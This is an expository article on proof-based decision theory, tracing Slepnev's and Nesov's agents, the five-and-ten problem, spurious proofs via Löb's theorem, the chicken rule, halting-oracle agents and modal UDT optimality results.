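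- T can also prove what U really returns, from a record of U's run. If T is consistent, the two values agree, so U really returns u.
- U returns either 1,000,000 or 1,000. A found a theorem with 1,000,000 in it and acted on the highest number it found, so u is at least 1,000,000.
- Therefore u is 1,000,000, and A took one box.

The same reasoning applies beyond Newcomb's problem. A takes the best action if T is consistent, U depends only on what A returns, and N is large enough for the straightforward proof about that action. Slepnev added that this is no longer guaranteed if U inspects A's source code or counts its processor cycles. U could then penalise this particular program, and no design does well in every such world.

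A can't use this argument itself, because the argument assumes that T is consistent, which T can't prove. In fact, if T is consistent, it has no proof of "A() = 1" that is even a little shorter than N. Suppose it had one. A few more lines would give "A() ≠ 2", and from there "A() = 2 implies U() = 5,000,000". A would find this theorem and return 2, so T would have proved a falsehood. T does prove "A() = 1" eventually, but that proof records A's whole run, including every proof A checked, so it is much longer than N. Although A has complete information about itself and its world, it can't rule out either action before choosing.

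Slepnev's title refers to the way a deterministic program compares things it "could" do without ever deriving a contradiction, although all but one of them are mathematically impossible. He claimed this only for an agent reasoning about itself. A could not use the same method to work out what would happen if an unrelated program B acted differently, because A's choice does not make statements about B true.

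### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Most control problems specify which variable to set. A thermostat sets the heating, the temperature depends on that setting, and the problem is to find the best one. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, pointed out that U contains no such variable. U is a constant program, which means it takes no parameters and its code fixes its output. Even the calls to A don't provide a variable, because we could replace each call with A's own code, and then no single element of U would stand out as the thing to vary.

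Nesov's second version of Newcomb's problem shows why this matters. The predictor now runs a different program, A2, which is known to return the same value as A but need not resemble it:

```
def U2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

Someone who treats the one visible call to A as the variable will hold box2 fixed and find that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, which is the causal decision theorist's answer. Nesov's third version makes this mistake even more tempting, because it passes A's action to the world program as an explicit parameter while the prediction still comes from A2. He advises putting the parameter back into the program, ignoring where the program was split, and working out from scratch how the result depends on A.

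If T proves "A2() = A()", a proof search can derive from the supposition that A() = 2 that A2() = 2, that the opaque box is empty, and that U2 returns 1,000. The same steps give 1,000,000 for one-boxing. U need not mention A. Nesov remarked in a comment on Slepnev's post that the world program might contain only A1 and A2, while the agent knows its own code in a third form, A3. If T proves all three equal, the agent decides as before.

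Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an unfamiliar form. Here that becomes the mathematical question of whether T has a short enough proof that the two programs return the same value. By Rice's theorem, no method can settle every such question, so A will miss some connections, but the ones it finds are real.

It may still seem odd to speak of controlling a program whose output is already fixed. Nesov's answer starts from what the agent can find out. A usually can't work out U's output directly, but there is one set of statements whose truth it can settle as it likes, namely those about its own action. Suppose that A has proved

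"A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, and A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000".

Nesov calls a statement like this a moral argument for returning 1. One half must be true merely because its "if" part is false, and A doesn't know which half. By returning 1, A makes the first "if" part true, so U returns 1,000,000.

He called this ambient control, and the theory of it ambient decision theory, because the agent exerts control from no particular place. "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", he wrote, and part of its job is to find out what depends on it.

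The design is nevertheless agent-centred. Every theorem that A looks for states what follows from "A() = a", the statement that A itself takes action a, even though A may turn out to influence the world through any number of other programs.

One commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* asked whether the proofs were necessary, since A could replace every call to itself in U with the constant 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and keep whichever constant scored higher. Slepnev granted that his algorithm adds little for worlds where the calls are easy to identify. It can, however, detect when a program like A2 always returns the same value as A. He also called the scheme completely impractical, since its purpose was to show that a program can know itself perfectly and still consider alternatives.

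### What proofs add and what they leave out

Dai's algorithm doesn't specify the mathematical intuition module, so we can say what the agent does only after assuming what probabilities the module assigns. Slepnev's agent is fully specified once U, T and N are given, so people can prove theorems about what it does, such as the one about one-boxing.

A further advantage came up in the comments. One reader had hoped to judge a module by how much probability it gives to false statements, but realized that this doesn't work. Suppose U returns 1,000 if A returns 1, and 5 if A returns 2. A malicious module gives 99% probability to "A() = 1 implies U() = 1" and to "A() = 2 implies U() = 5". An agent that relies on it returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because A did not return 1. The agent has therefore lost 995 units of utility even though the module gave high probability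 only to true statements. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem because it relies only on statements it can prove, and T easily proves that returning 1 yields 1,000.

In exchange, the agent gives up degrees of belief. In counterfactual mugging, Dai's agent can act on a slight probabilistic link between its output and the prediction, but Slepnev's agent needs a proof of U's exact value. If the predictor's code is too complicated to analyse within the limit, Slepnev's agent finds no theorem about either action and takes its default action, even if there is overwhelming evidence that its output and the prediction are linked.

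One commenter tried to restore uncertainty to the agent's reasoning by having it look for proofs of "if X is true and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is any unproved assumption, and give each result a weight that shrinks with the length of X. But X can be a short contradiction, which gets a high weight and implies anything, including arbitrarily high values of u. The commenter conceded that the proposal did not work as intended.

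A has similar trouble predicting other agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of A, T proves that both return the same value, so each finds that cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, and both cooperate. Slepnev thought that making the payoffs even slightly unequal "breaks everything", because the players then maximise different quantities and are no longer the same program. To predict the other player, A would have to prove that the other's search won't find a theorem with a higher number in it, which again requires proving that T is consistent.

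This design clearly separates the inference system (steps 1 and 2) from the decision rule (step 3). If step 3 instead returned the action with the lowest u, the search would still find the same two theorems about Newcomb's problem, because their proofs use only U's code, but A would take both boxes. The inference system is therefore disinterested, in Nesov's sense.

In the comments, a reader proposed adding the agent's goal to the theory as an axiom that A does not take an action if another action implies a higher utility. In Newcomb's problem, A() = 1 soon follows from the enlarged theory. This implies that A() ≠ 2, and therefore that "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000". The axiom then implies that A does not return 1, which is a contradiction. The reply was that the rules linking arguments to actions should stay outside the theory that produces the arguments.

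But step 3 is part of A's source code, and T can prove things about source code. If we change the decision rule, a theorem whose proof depends on how A uses theorems may no longer be provable.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. U returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. The agent should obviously take the $10, but agents like Slepnev's could get such a problem wrong. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with seeing this first.

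Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the failure with an agent that differs a little from Slepnev's. It spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form

"A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, since $5 is less than $10.

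Let φ be the statement "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0". T can reason as follows from the two source codes:

1. Suppose that φ is provable, that is, Prf(φ).
2. If the search runs long enough, A finds a proof of φ. In φ, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of φ is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
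5. Both halves are true, so φ is true.

These steps prove "Prf(φ) implies φ" in T, so T proves φ by Löb's theorem. If A searches long enough, it finds a proof of φ and takes the $5.

Step 2 assumes that A finds a proof of φ before time runs out, while Prf(φ) means only that a proof exists. Löb's theorem in its usual form puts no bound on the length of proofs, so a rigorous treatment of an agent with a time limit uses a version for proofs of bounded length and a long enough time limit. The order of the search doesn't matter for this agent, because it takes the $5 if it finds any proof with x greater than y, no matter what else it finds.

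T has proved nothing false here, because φ is true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5. T also proves the sensible statement "A() = 10 implies U() = 10". If A took the $10, this statement and the second half of φ would contradict each other, so together they show that A doesn't take it, which is correct.

Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of φ a spurious proof. In Soares and Fallenstein's example with the actions High, Med and Low, such a proof misled only an outside procedure judging the program. In the five-and-ten problem, A itself acts on the proof. It avoids the $10 because of φ, which is true only because A avoids the $10. Further reasoning doesn't help, since any correct reasoning about A confirms that it takes the $5.

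One might blame the agent's design, which treats $10 as the default and goes looking for reasons to take $5. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent without this bias. For each action it tries the possible utilities in a fixed order, keeps the first one that T proves, and then takes the action with the higher result. (His agent can tell whether any given statement is provable, which avoids searches that never end.) The argument for taking $5 now runs like this:

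1. T proves "A() = 5 implies U() = 5", and proves that A finds this.
2. Suppose that T proves "A() = 5". Then it also proves "A() ≠ 10", and hence "A() = 10 implies U() = 0".
3. A finds this last theorem and keeps 0 as the value of taking $10.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, A returns 5.

So "Prf(A() = 5) implies A() = 5" is a theorem, and by Löb's theorem so is "A() = 5". This time the argument depends on the order of the search. Step 3 works only if T can prove that A tries 0 before 10 when it evaluates the $10 bill. Otherwise A might keep the sensible value of 10, since T proves that too. Step 1 also relies on knowing which theorem about the $5 bill A will find first. Benson-Tilsen notes that these steps can't always be available. If they were, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove that A takes the $10, and T would be inconsistent.

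His main theorem gives the agent's action for any order in terms of only the true utilities and the first number the agent tries for each action. With two actions, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first number it tries for the better action is lower than both the first number it tries for the worse action and the worse action's true utility. An agent that tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill therefore takes the $5. If it tries 10 first for both, it takes the $10. If it tries 0 first for both, its choice depends on its tie-breaking rule.

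An agent that doesn't know the true utilities in advance can be sure of the best result only if it tries the highest possible number first for every action. Benson-Tilsen treats this as a form of the chicken rule, by which an agent takes any action that T proves it will not take. *A different angle on UDT* describes a similar procedure, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first strategy that provably leads to one of them. It never reaches a spurious proof of a bad outcome because it finds the proof of a better one first.

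No real agent can be sure how it will act, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty is enough to solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. They imagine an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that if it went right, it would be insane and terrible things would follow. If this is why it always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

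One reader of Demski and Garrabrant's earlier post *Decision Theory* (2018) took the idea further, proposing an agent that keeps an infinitesimal chance of taking each action and ignores any proof about what it will certainly do. Garrabrant replied with an example in which twins run the same code. Each chooses between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignores proofs about itself, it can still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes $5, which makes taking $10 look worthless. The reader answered that no such proof exists, because the twin also has an infinitesimal chance of deviating. Garrabrant objected more broadly that the proposal depends on someone correctly drawing a clean line between the agent and everything else.

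### The length limit

Slepnev's 2010 agent usually gets the five-and-ten problem right. The theorem "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" has a short proof, so the agent finds it and takes the $10, for the reason given for Newcomb's problem. Even if T also proved "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", the agent would act on the theorem with the higher utility.

The limit on proof length helps in two ways. First, it makes the number of proofs finite, so the agent can check all of them before it acts, and its choice doesn't depend on which theorem it finds first. Second, it excludes the record of A's own run, which proves that A does not take the $5. From this, T can derive "A() = 5 implies U() = u" for every u, so an agent whose search included those theorems would find no highest number to act on.

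This protection fails if N is too small for the world in question. Slepnev later gave an example that amounts to adding a long computation to the branch of U that returns 10. The natural proof about the $10 bill has to cover the whole computation, so it may exceed N. An agent that finds only "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" takes the $5. The spurious proof in favour of $5 stays about as long as before, because it doesn't depend on what happens in the other branch. Looking at the shortest proofs first therefore doesn't solve the problem. As Demski and Garrabrant also observe, it works in the simple five-and-ten problem, where the natural proofs are very short, but can fail when the world is harder to predict. If the long computation ends by returning 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the $5 because of the spurious proof and be right to do so.

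For any particular U, a large enough N solves the problem. But in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev objected that N is "a magic constant in the code" that can't be derived from the world program alone. Whatever N we choose, some world will need longer proofs. If we remove the limit, the agent needs another rule for when to stop searching. If it stops once it has a theorem about each action, it may find what Slepnev called a "silly" counterfactual before the "serious" one, act on it, and thereby make it true. Slepnev thought the bigger problem was that nobody could say exactly how the two differ.

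Commenters on that post made two suggestions. One was to call a conditional silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its "if" part. Slepnev replied that he could make this criterion fail by altering the formal system so that some proofs became longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would have to depend on the details of how T lists its proofs, and he knew of no way to reason formally about those. The other suggestion was to trust any theorem that can be proved without examining A's code, like the two in Newcomb's problem. But the agent is not told which parts of U are copies of itself. When the predictor runs A2, A has to examine its own code to prove even the sensible theorem.

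Proof length remained an appealing criterion, and Scott Garrabrant later made an informal conjecture based on it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a counterexample using two small programs, A and U, that can determine whether PA proves a given statement. If A returns 2, U returns 5. If A returns 1, U returns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. A returns 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", and 2 otherwise.

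PA is presumably consistent, so returning 1 should be worth 10. But the following argument can be carried out in PA. Suppose A returns 1. Then PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10". PA also proves that A returns 1, because it can verify that A's condition has been met. So PA proves that U returns 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U returns 0. PA thus proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", and A returns 2 and gets 5. The proof does not rely on "A() ≠ 1", which PA cannot prove here if it is consistent, so a proof can give the wrong value for an action without ever ruling that action out.

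## The agent with a halting oracle and its versions in provability logic

In December 2011 Slepnev removed the length limit N by giving the agent a halting oracle, which no real computer can have. This imaginary device reports whether any given ordinary program ever stops. To learn whether T proves φ, the agent asks the oracle about a program that goes through T's proofs one by one and stops only when it finds a proof of φ.

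*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents the basic idea as joint work with Nesov. A and U can both consult the oracle, and A has the source code of both programs. It then does the following:

1. If T proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, it returns a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, it finds a number u such that T proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such u, the agent gives up. (Slepnev's pseudocode tells it to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".)
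3. It returns the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. Nesov recalled in the comments that he had explicitly stated the rule that April, for agents without oracles, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". A few days before the post appeared, Slepnev described an oracle thought experiment, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result with an oracle.

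One commenter objected that a halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't call the oracle, and A does call it. Slepnev replied that A uses the oracle only to check whether searches through proofs halt, and those searches don't call the oracle. The proofs are of statements about A and U, however, so T must include some assumptions about the oracle. Weak assumptions seem to be enough, such as that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

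### Why the agent one-boxes

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 again mean taking only the opaque box and 2 mean taking both. The proof that A returns 1 uses two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** *T proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000".* Both theorems follow from U's code without any analysis of A, as they did for the 2010 agent.

**Lemma 2.** *If T is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.* Suppose T also proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 42". U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so T would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make A return an action that T proves it does not return, so T would be unsound. The same argument works for any other wrong number and for action 2.

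If T is sound, it also can't prove A() ≠ 1 or A() ≠ 2 in any other way, because step 1 would again make one of its theorems false. So A moves on to step 2, where it finds 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, whatever order it searches in, because T proves no other payoff for either action. A returns 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

Slepnev originally wrote that a violation of Lemma 2 would make T inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The difference can change the agent's choice. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. This T is consistent if PA is. Suppose step 1 checks action 1 before action 2.

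- From the false axiom, T proves that T itself proves everything, including A() ≠ 1. So T proves that A returns 1 at its first check, and therefore that A() ≠ 2.
- T does not really prove A() ≠ 1, because together with its proof of A() = 1 that would be a contradiction, and T is consistent.
- So the first check finds nothing, the second check finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and A returns 2.

This agent takes both boxes regardless of what they contain. The discussion below the post showed that, when there are two actions, the argument requires T to be consistent and to stay consistent when we add the axiom that T is consistent. Every sound system meets this condition.

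T can't prove Lemma 2, even in a version without the "if". The lemma lists statements that T does not prove. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving within T that T fails to prove even one would also prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. T also can't prove that A one-boxes. If it did, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and A would return 2.

One reader suspected a contradiction here, since a proof that A() = 1 leads to a proof that A() ≠ 2, which is what step 1 searches for. But step 1 searches only for proofs in T. If T is PA, we can carry out the argument in a stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory. If A used those axioms as T, we would have to assume that they are sound to predict what A does.

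The oracle matters because T can eventually prove what the 2010 agent returns, by recording its whole run. A run of the oracle agent includes the oracle's answers, some of which are that a certain statement has no proof. T can't prove such an answer correct, because that would again amount to proving its own consistency. In Slepnev's words, the oracle ensures that determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach".

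### Optimal relative to T

Slepnev chose this design mainly because it gives "optimal" a clear meaning. If T proves that some action is best, the agent takes that action. For the 2010 agent, this was guaranteed only if N was large enough. In the new design, T assigns at most one utility to each action, so the same action can't have both a "silly" counterfactual and a "serious" one.

A commenter made the more general point that for every action a, including those that A never takes, T remains consistent if we add "A() = a" as an axiom. T therefore gives a coherent account of what follows from each action. The commenter later found this less interesting, because one could get the same effect by replacing every occurrence of A in the world program with an equivalent program that T cannot analyse. But anyone who can find every occurrence of A has already solved the problem that the construction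 was supposed to solve.

The chicken rule does not mention utility, and a sound T never triggers it. The oracle still favors no outcome, but the decision rule now includes a clause whose only purpose and effect is to keep T from proving certain statements about A.

No computer can run this design. Slepnev accepted this because he was trying to define optimisation before building an optimiser. He was also wary of simpler ways to keep T from ruling out actions. One reader suggested assuming that each agent has a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random. Slepnev answered that the agent's copies would then have to malfunction together.

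For example, suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent normally takes both boxes, and that the run that predicts its choice and the run that makes it fail independently of each other. If the agent takes one box, the choosing run has failed, but the predicting run probably has not, so the opaque box is probably empty. One-boxing then looks worth almost nothing, and the agent keeps taking both boxes. If the two runs always failed together, one-boxing would look worth a million dollars, but Slepnev thought it was unrealistic to assume this in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

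The other drawback is that the agent gives up if T proves no utility for one of its actions. A reader suggested counting such an action as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was uncomfortable calling it optimal, because these worlds often come from games between players who differ. When two copies of A play a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the proof for Newcomb's problem carries over and both cooperate. According to a comment on the post, games between different programs looked moderately difficult, and for players with different payoffs "we have no foothold at all".

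Even simple opponents caused trouble. Suppose that B cooperates if T proves A() = B(), and defects otherwise. Slepnev gave an eight-step argument that A would give up and B would defect. A reader pointed out that one step was too general, since it would also show that T cannot prove A() = A(), and Slepnev conceded the mistake.

### Playing chicken without an oracle

In 2023 a writer on LessWrong independently reinvented the chicken rule, in a form that an ordinary computer could run in principle, and Nesov told them the rule's existing name. For each action a in turn, the agent goes through T's proofs in order of length, shortest first. If it reaches a proof of "A() = a implies U() = u", it records u and moves on to the next action. If it reaches a proof of "A() ≠ a" first, it returns a immediately. After the last action, it returns the action with the highest recorded utility.

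Let n be the length of the shortest proof that assigns a utility to action a. If T is consistent, it has no proof of A() ≠ a of length n or less. If it had one, the agent would find it and return a. That run would be finite and use no oracle, so T could also prove A() = a from a record of it, which would make T inconsistent. The agent therefore never relies on a conditional that T proves by first refuting its "if" part, since such a proof would contain a shorter proof of A() ≠ a. A designer who wants to rule out longer refutations too can have the agent keep looking for them for a while after it has found a utility.

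This version needs only consistency and has no fixed limit N, but it halts only if every action has a provable utility. Its guarantee rules out misleading theorems proved by refuting the "if" part, but it doesn't rule out a spurious proof that avoids this step and is shorter than the sensible one.

### Agents that know their search order

Benson-Tilsen's agents have an oracle but no explicit chicken rule, and they keep the first utility that T proves for each action. His worlds are well behaved, meaning that U depends only on what A returns and T can prove the true utility of each action. His proofs show why only the first number the agent tries for each action matters.

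Suppose that action a is truly worth u and that the agent tries the number f first. T proves "A() = a implies U() = u", so the search for a stops at u at the latest. If it stopped at a number other than f or u, T would prove two different utilities for a, and therefore that A() ≠ a. T would then prove every conditional about a, including the one for f, so the search would have stopped at f first. The agent therefore keeps either f or u, and T can prove that it does.

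Now suppose that some other action b has a true utility and a first number that are both higher than f. Then A never takes a, however large u is:

1. Suppose that T proves A() ≠ a.
2. Then the agent keeps f as the value of a.
3. For b it keeps either the true utility or the first number, and both are higher than f.
4. So the agent does not take a.

These steps can all be carried out in T, so by Löb's theorem T proves A() ≠ a. The result extends to any number of actions, and one pass through the list is enough to predict the agent's choice. For example, an agent might face three actions with these values:

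| Action | True utility | First number tried |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 0 |
| Med | 20 | 5 |
| Low | 10 | 15 |

The agent first tries 0 for High and 5 for Med, and both of Low's numbers are higher than these. It therefore takes neither High nor Med, and gets 10 when it could have had 30.

The same argument shows why the agent is safe only if it tries the highest possible number first for every action. If a utility above the lowest first number is possible, then in some world another action has that utility, and the agent will avoid the action with the lowest first number there, even if it is the best one. If every first number is infinity, a proof of A() ≠ a would make the agent keep infinity for a, and it would then take some action that T proves it does not take. The chicken rule works in the same way, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that "Playing chicken is the only way to win" for agents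 of this kind.

He isn't happy with the conclusion. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and nobody has shown that an agent able to edit its source code would keep the rule. The rule also responds only to proofs in T. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose just before it decides, and at no other time. Somebody with its brain scans could show that it will take the $5, and the rule would not prevent this.

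### Modal UDT

Slepnev later redefined the agent in provability logic, the part of logic that studies what systems like PA can prove about their own proofs. Its formulas combine whole statements using "and", "or", "not", "implies" and Prf. Löb's theorem is one of its principles. Provability logic is a kind of modal logic, so the resulting theory is called modal UDT. Fallenstein's tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains the translation with a small example.

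U returns 10 if A takes action a₁ and 5 if it takes a₂. A takes a₁ if PA proves "A() = a₁ implies U() = 10", and otherwise takes a₂. Write p for "A takes a₁" and q for "U returns 10". From the two programs, PA proves

p if and only if Prf(p implies q), and q if and only if p.

Replacing q with p in the first formula gives

p if and only if Prf(p implies p).

PA proves "p implies p" no matter what p says, so p is true, and A takes a₁.

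In the last formula, p appears on the right only inside Prf, because A can only check what is provable about U. U can run A, but if A also ran U, neither would ever finish. By the fixed point theorem of provability logic, every formula of this form has a solution that does not contain p, and all its solutions are equivalent. An ordinary program can find the solution and check whether it is true. So we can compute what the agent does in any problem that we can write in this language, even though the agent itself needs an oracle.

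The general version handles any finite number of actions and outcomes. The agent works through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one of them, or a default action if there is no such action.

This procedure doesn't need a separate chicken rule, because PA can rule out an action only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway. If PA proves A() ≠ a, then it also proves "A() = a implies the best outcome", so the search ends while the agent is still checking the best outcome. The agent then returns some action that provably leads to that outcome, and since PA is sound, the outcome really occurs.

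Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, go slightly further and claim that PA can never prove that the agent rejects an option. Fallenstein's example is an exception, because in it PA proves that A takes a₁. PA therefore also proves that A does not take a₂, which gives the spurious theorem "A() = a₂ implies U() = 10". The theorem does no harm, because the agent asks about a₁ first and has already chosen.

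### When modal UDT is optimal

A decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chose that action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* builds on an earlier theorem: for every provably fair problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ added as an axiom.

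To prove this, let φ state which outcome each action actually leads to. The agent can then prove the true outcome of every action. The enlarged system is sound, so if the agent acted on a proof of an outcome better than the best of these, it would actually receive that outcome. Since no agent can, the agent never acts on such a proof.

Fallenstein proved a stronger theorem after a suggestion from a commenter. On a provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any theory we can define in provability logic, as long as modal UDT's proof system can prove what that theory does and what outcome it gets. It is enough to add to PA the axioms that PA is consistent, that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on for enough steps. We therefore don't have to write an axiom for each problem that contains the answer, which may look like cheating.

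But no fixed set of axioms is enough for every fair problem. For any given decision theory, we can build a world that computes what the theory would do in that same world. An agent that takes the same action gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes any other action gets the best one. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. The theory gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes a different action does better. Modal UDT with stronger axioms can also do better, because it is a different theory from the one whose action the world computes.

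The guarantee also disappears when the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. For example, one world might give a good outcome exactly if PA proves that A takes action a, and another exactly if PA proves that A takes b. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first world, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second. No agent definable in provability logic succeeds in both. If PA were inconsistent, the answer to every question such an agent asked about provability would be yes, so it would act the same way in both worlds. PA can prove this. If the agent succeeded in both worlds, PA would also prove that it acts differently in them, and would therefore prove its own consistency.

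### A proof about the wrong worlds

In a variant of the five-and-ten problem, the agent can do badly even when PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays nothing if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and $10 otherwise.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets $10, because PA does not prove falsehoods. Modal UDT takes action 2. The argument turns on the statement

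C: "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1".

PA can prove C using Löb's theorem, by first showing that Prf(C) implies C:

1. Suppose that PA proves C. By the rules of this world, PA then proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".
2. Suppose also that A returns 1. PA proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 5", so the agent's search never gets as far as the worst outcome. It must have returned 1 because PA proves that action 1 leads to $10 or to $5.
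3. That theorem contradicts "A() = 1 implies U() = 0" unless A() ≠ 1. So PA proves A() ≠ 1.
4. We have shown that if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1, which is C.

PA proves C by Löb's theorem, and therefore proves that action 1 pays nothing. C is true, since PA is sound. If the agent took action 1, PA would have proved a falsehood, so the agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

PA does not prove A() ≠ 1. If it did, it would also prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", and the agent would have taken action 1. So the condition under which action 1 pays nothing is not met, and it is natural to think that the agent would have received $10 for taking action 1.

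We can explain what went wrong by treating the structures that satisfy PA's axioms as possible worlds. These structures include the ordinary natural numbers and others called non-standard models. PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in all of them. So when the agent works out what follows from A() = 1, it is in effect working out what happens in every structure where A returns 1. The ordinary numbers are not among these, since A actually returns 2. By C, the only structures left are ones in which "PA proves A() ≠ 1" counts as true, and these are exactly the structures in which action 1 yields nothing.

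The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example would go right only if a cosmic ray hit it, so it judges going right by what happens to damaged agents. Similarly, modal UDT judges action 1 by what happens in structures where arithmetic has strange proofs. The explicit chicken rule doesn't prevent this. By nearly the same argument, the 2011 agent, with PA as its theory T, also proves that action 1 yields nothing and takes action 2.

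Stronger axioms solve this particular problem. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, asks about action 1 first, and faces the same world, which still checks only what PA proves. If PA proved A() ≠ 1, the agent's first search would succeed and the agent would return 1. PA could then also prove A() = 1 from a record of the search, so PA would be inconsistent. The stronger system therefore proves that PA does not prove A() ≠ 1, and hence that action 1 pays $10, so the agent takes action 1. But the problem returns if the world checks what the stronger system proves instead.

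This failure is more serious for Slepnev's idea of optimality than the cases where the agent gives up, because in those cases the absence of a theorem at least shows that something is missing. In this example, PA proves that action 1 pays nothing and action 2 pays $5, so the agent's choice is optimal by the 2011 definition. That definition is only as good as its interpretation of "if A() = 1", which seems wrong here.

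### Is this the right kind of "if"?

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein give proof-based UDT a mixed assessment. Like Nesov, they value that nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world, which keeps the algorithm very short.

They illustrate the algorithm with a blackmail problem. A researcher obtains the agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher releases the virus only after predicting that the agent will pay. The agent first considers the best outcome, in which it loses nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed, but it does find a proof that refusing does, so it refuses. A causal decision theorist would pay once the virus was out, because by then paying costs less than refusing.

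Soares and Fallenstein accept the agent's use of a halting oracle, since the algorithm is meant to define the best policy rather than to find it in practice. They are more concerned that the agent needs a proof of the outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the world involves chance, or if other agents in it are themselves searching for proofs about what the agent will do.

Being able to prove more can also lower the agent's payoff. In a game from Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person knows that the agent is a powerful predictor, so the person writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

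Soares and Fallenstein worry most about programs that are not UDT agents. The argument that protects modal UDT from spurious proofs works only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Given the program that always returns Low, the same procedure can still recommend Med. They ask what it would mean for that program to choose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. They doubt that logical implication from "A() = a" is the right way to interpret "what would happen if". The modal counterexample supports this doubt, because in it the procedure reasons incorrectly about itself.

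The next step is to replace proofs with probabilities and have the agent condition on the statement that it takes a given action. This brings back the problem of actions to which the agent assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen considers a probabilistic chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any such action. He suspects that, in the framework he discusses for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this rule would only raise the probability of those actions from zero to an infinitesimal.

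## An agent misled by a valid proof

Slepnev's agents of 2010 and 2011 search for proofs themselves. His *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012) describes an agent that also accepts proofs from outside. The agent checks a proof before acting on it, but an adversary can still make it take the worse of two actions by giving it a valid proof.

The example settled a disagreement between Nesov and another LessWrong writer, orthonormal. In *Decision Theories* (2012), orthonormal imagined a tournament of programs that read each other's source code and then play games. A naive entrant would try to deduce its payoff from each move and choose the one with the highest payoff. orthonormal warned that rival programmers might write opponents that lead such an entrant to spurious conclusions.

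Nesov called this very speculative. An opponent could make the sensible proof longer, but Nesov expected the spurious proof to get longer too. Slepnev's world with a long computation in one branch shows that the spurious proof doesn't have to get longer. orthonormal imagined an entrant that explores proofs as a chess program explores moves, taking the most promising line first. The opponent's code might then contain a line of reasoning that looks promising and ends in an easy spurious proof.

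Nesov simplified the question by assuming that the agent starts by checking any proof it receives. To mislead the agent, the proof would have to establish what the agent does after reading that proof. The more the agent reads, the longer the proof must be, so Nesov could not see how the agent could read all of it, though he allowed that "some quining trick might work". Slepnev found such a trick, and Nesov conceded that orthonormal had been right.

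### The world, the agent and the supplier

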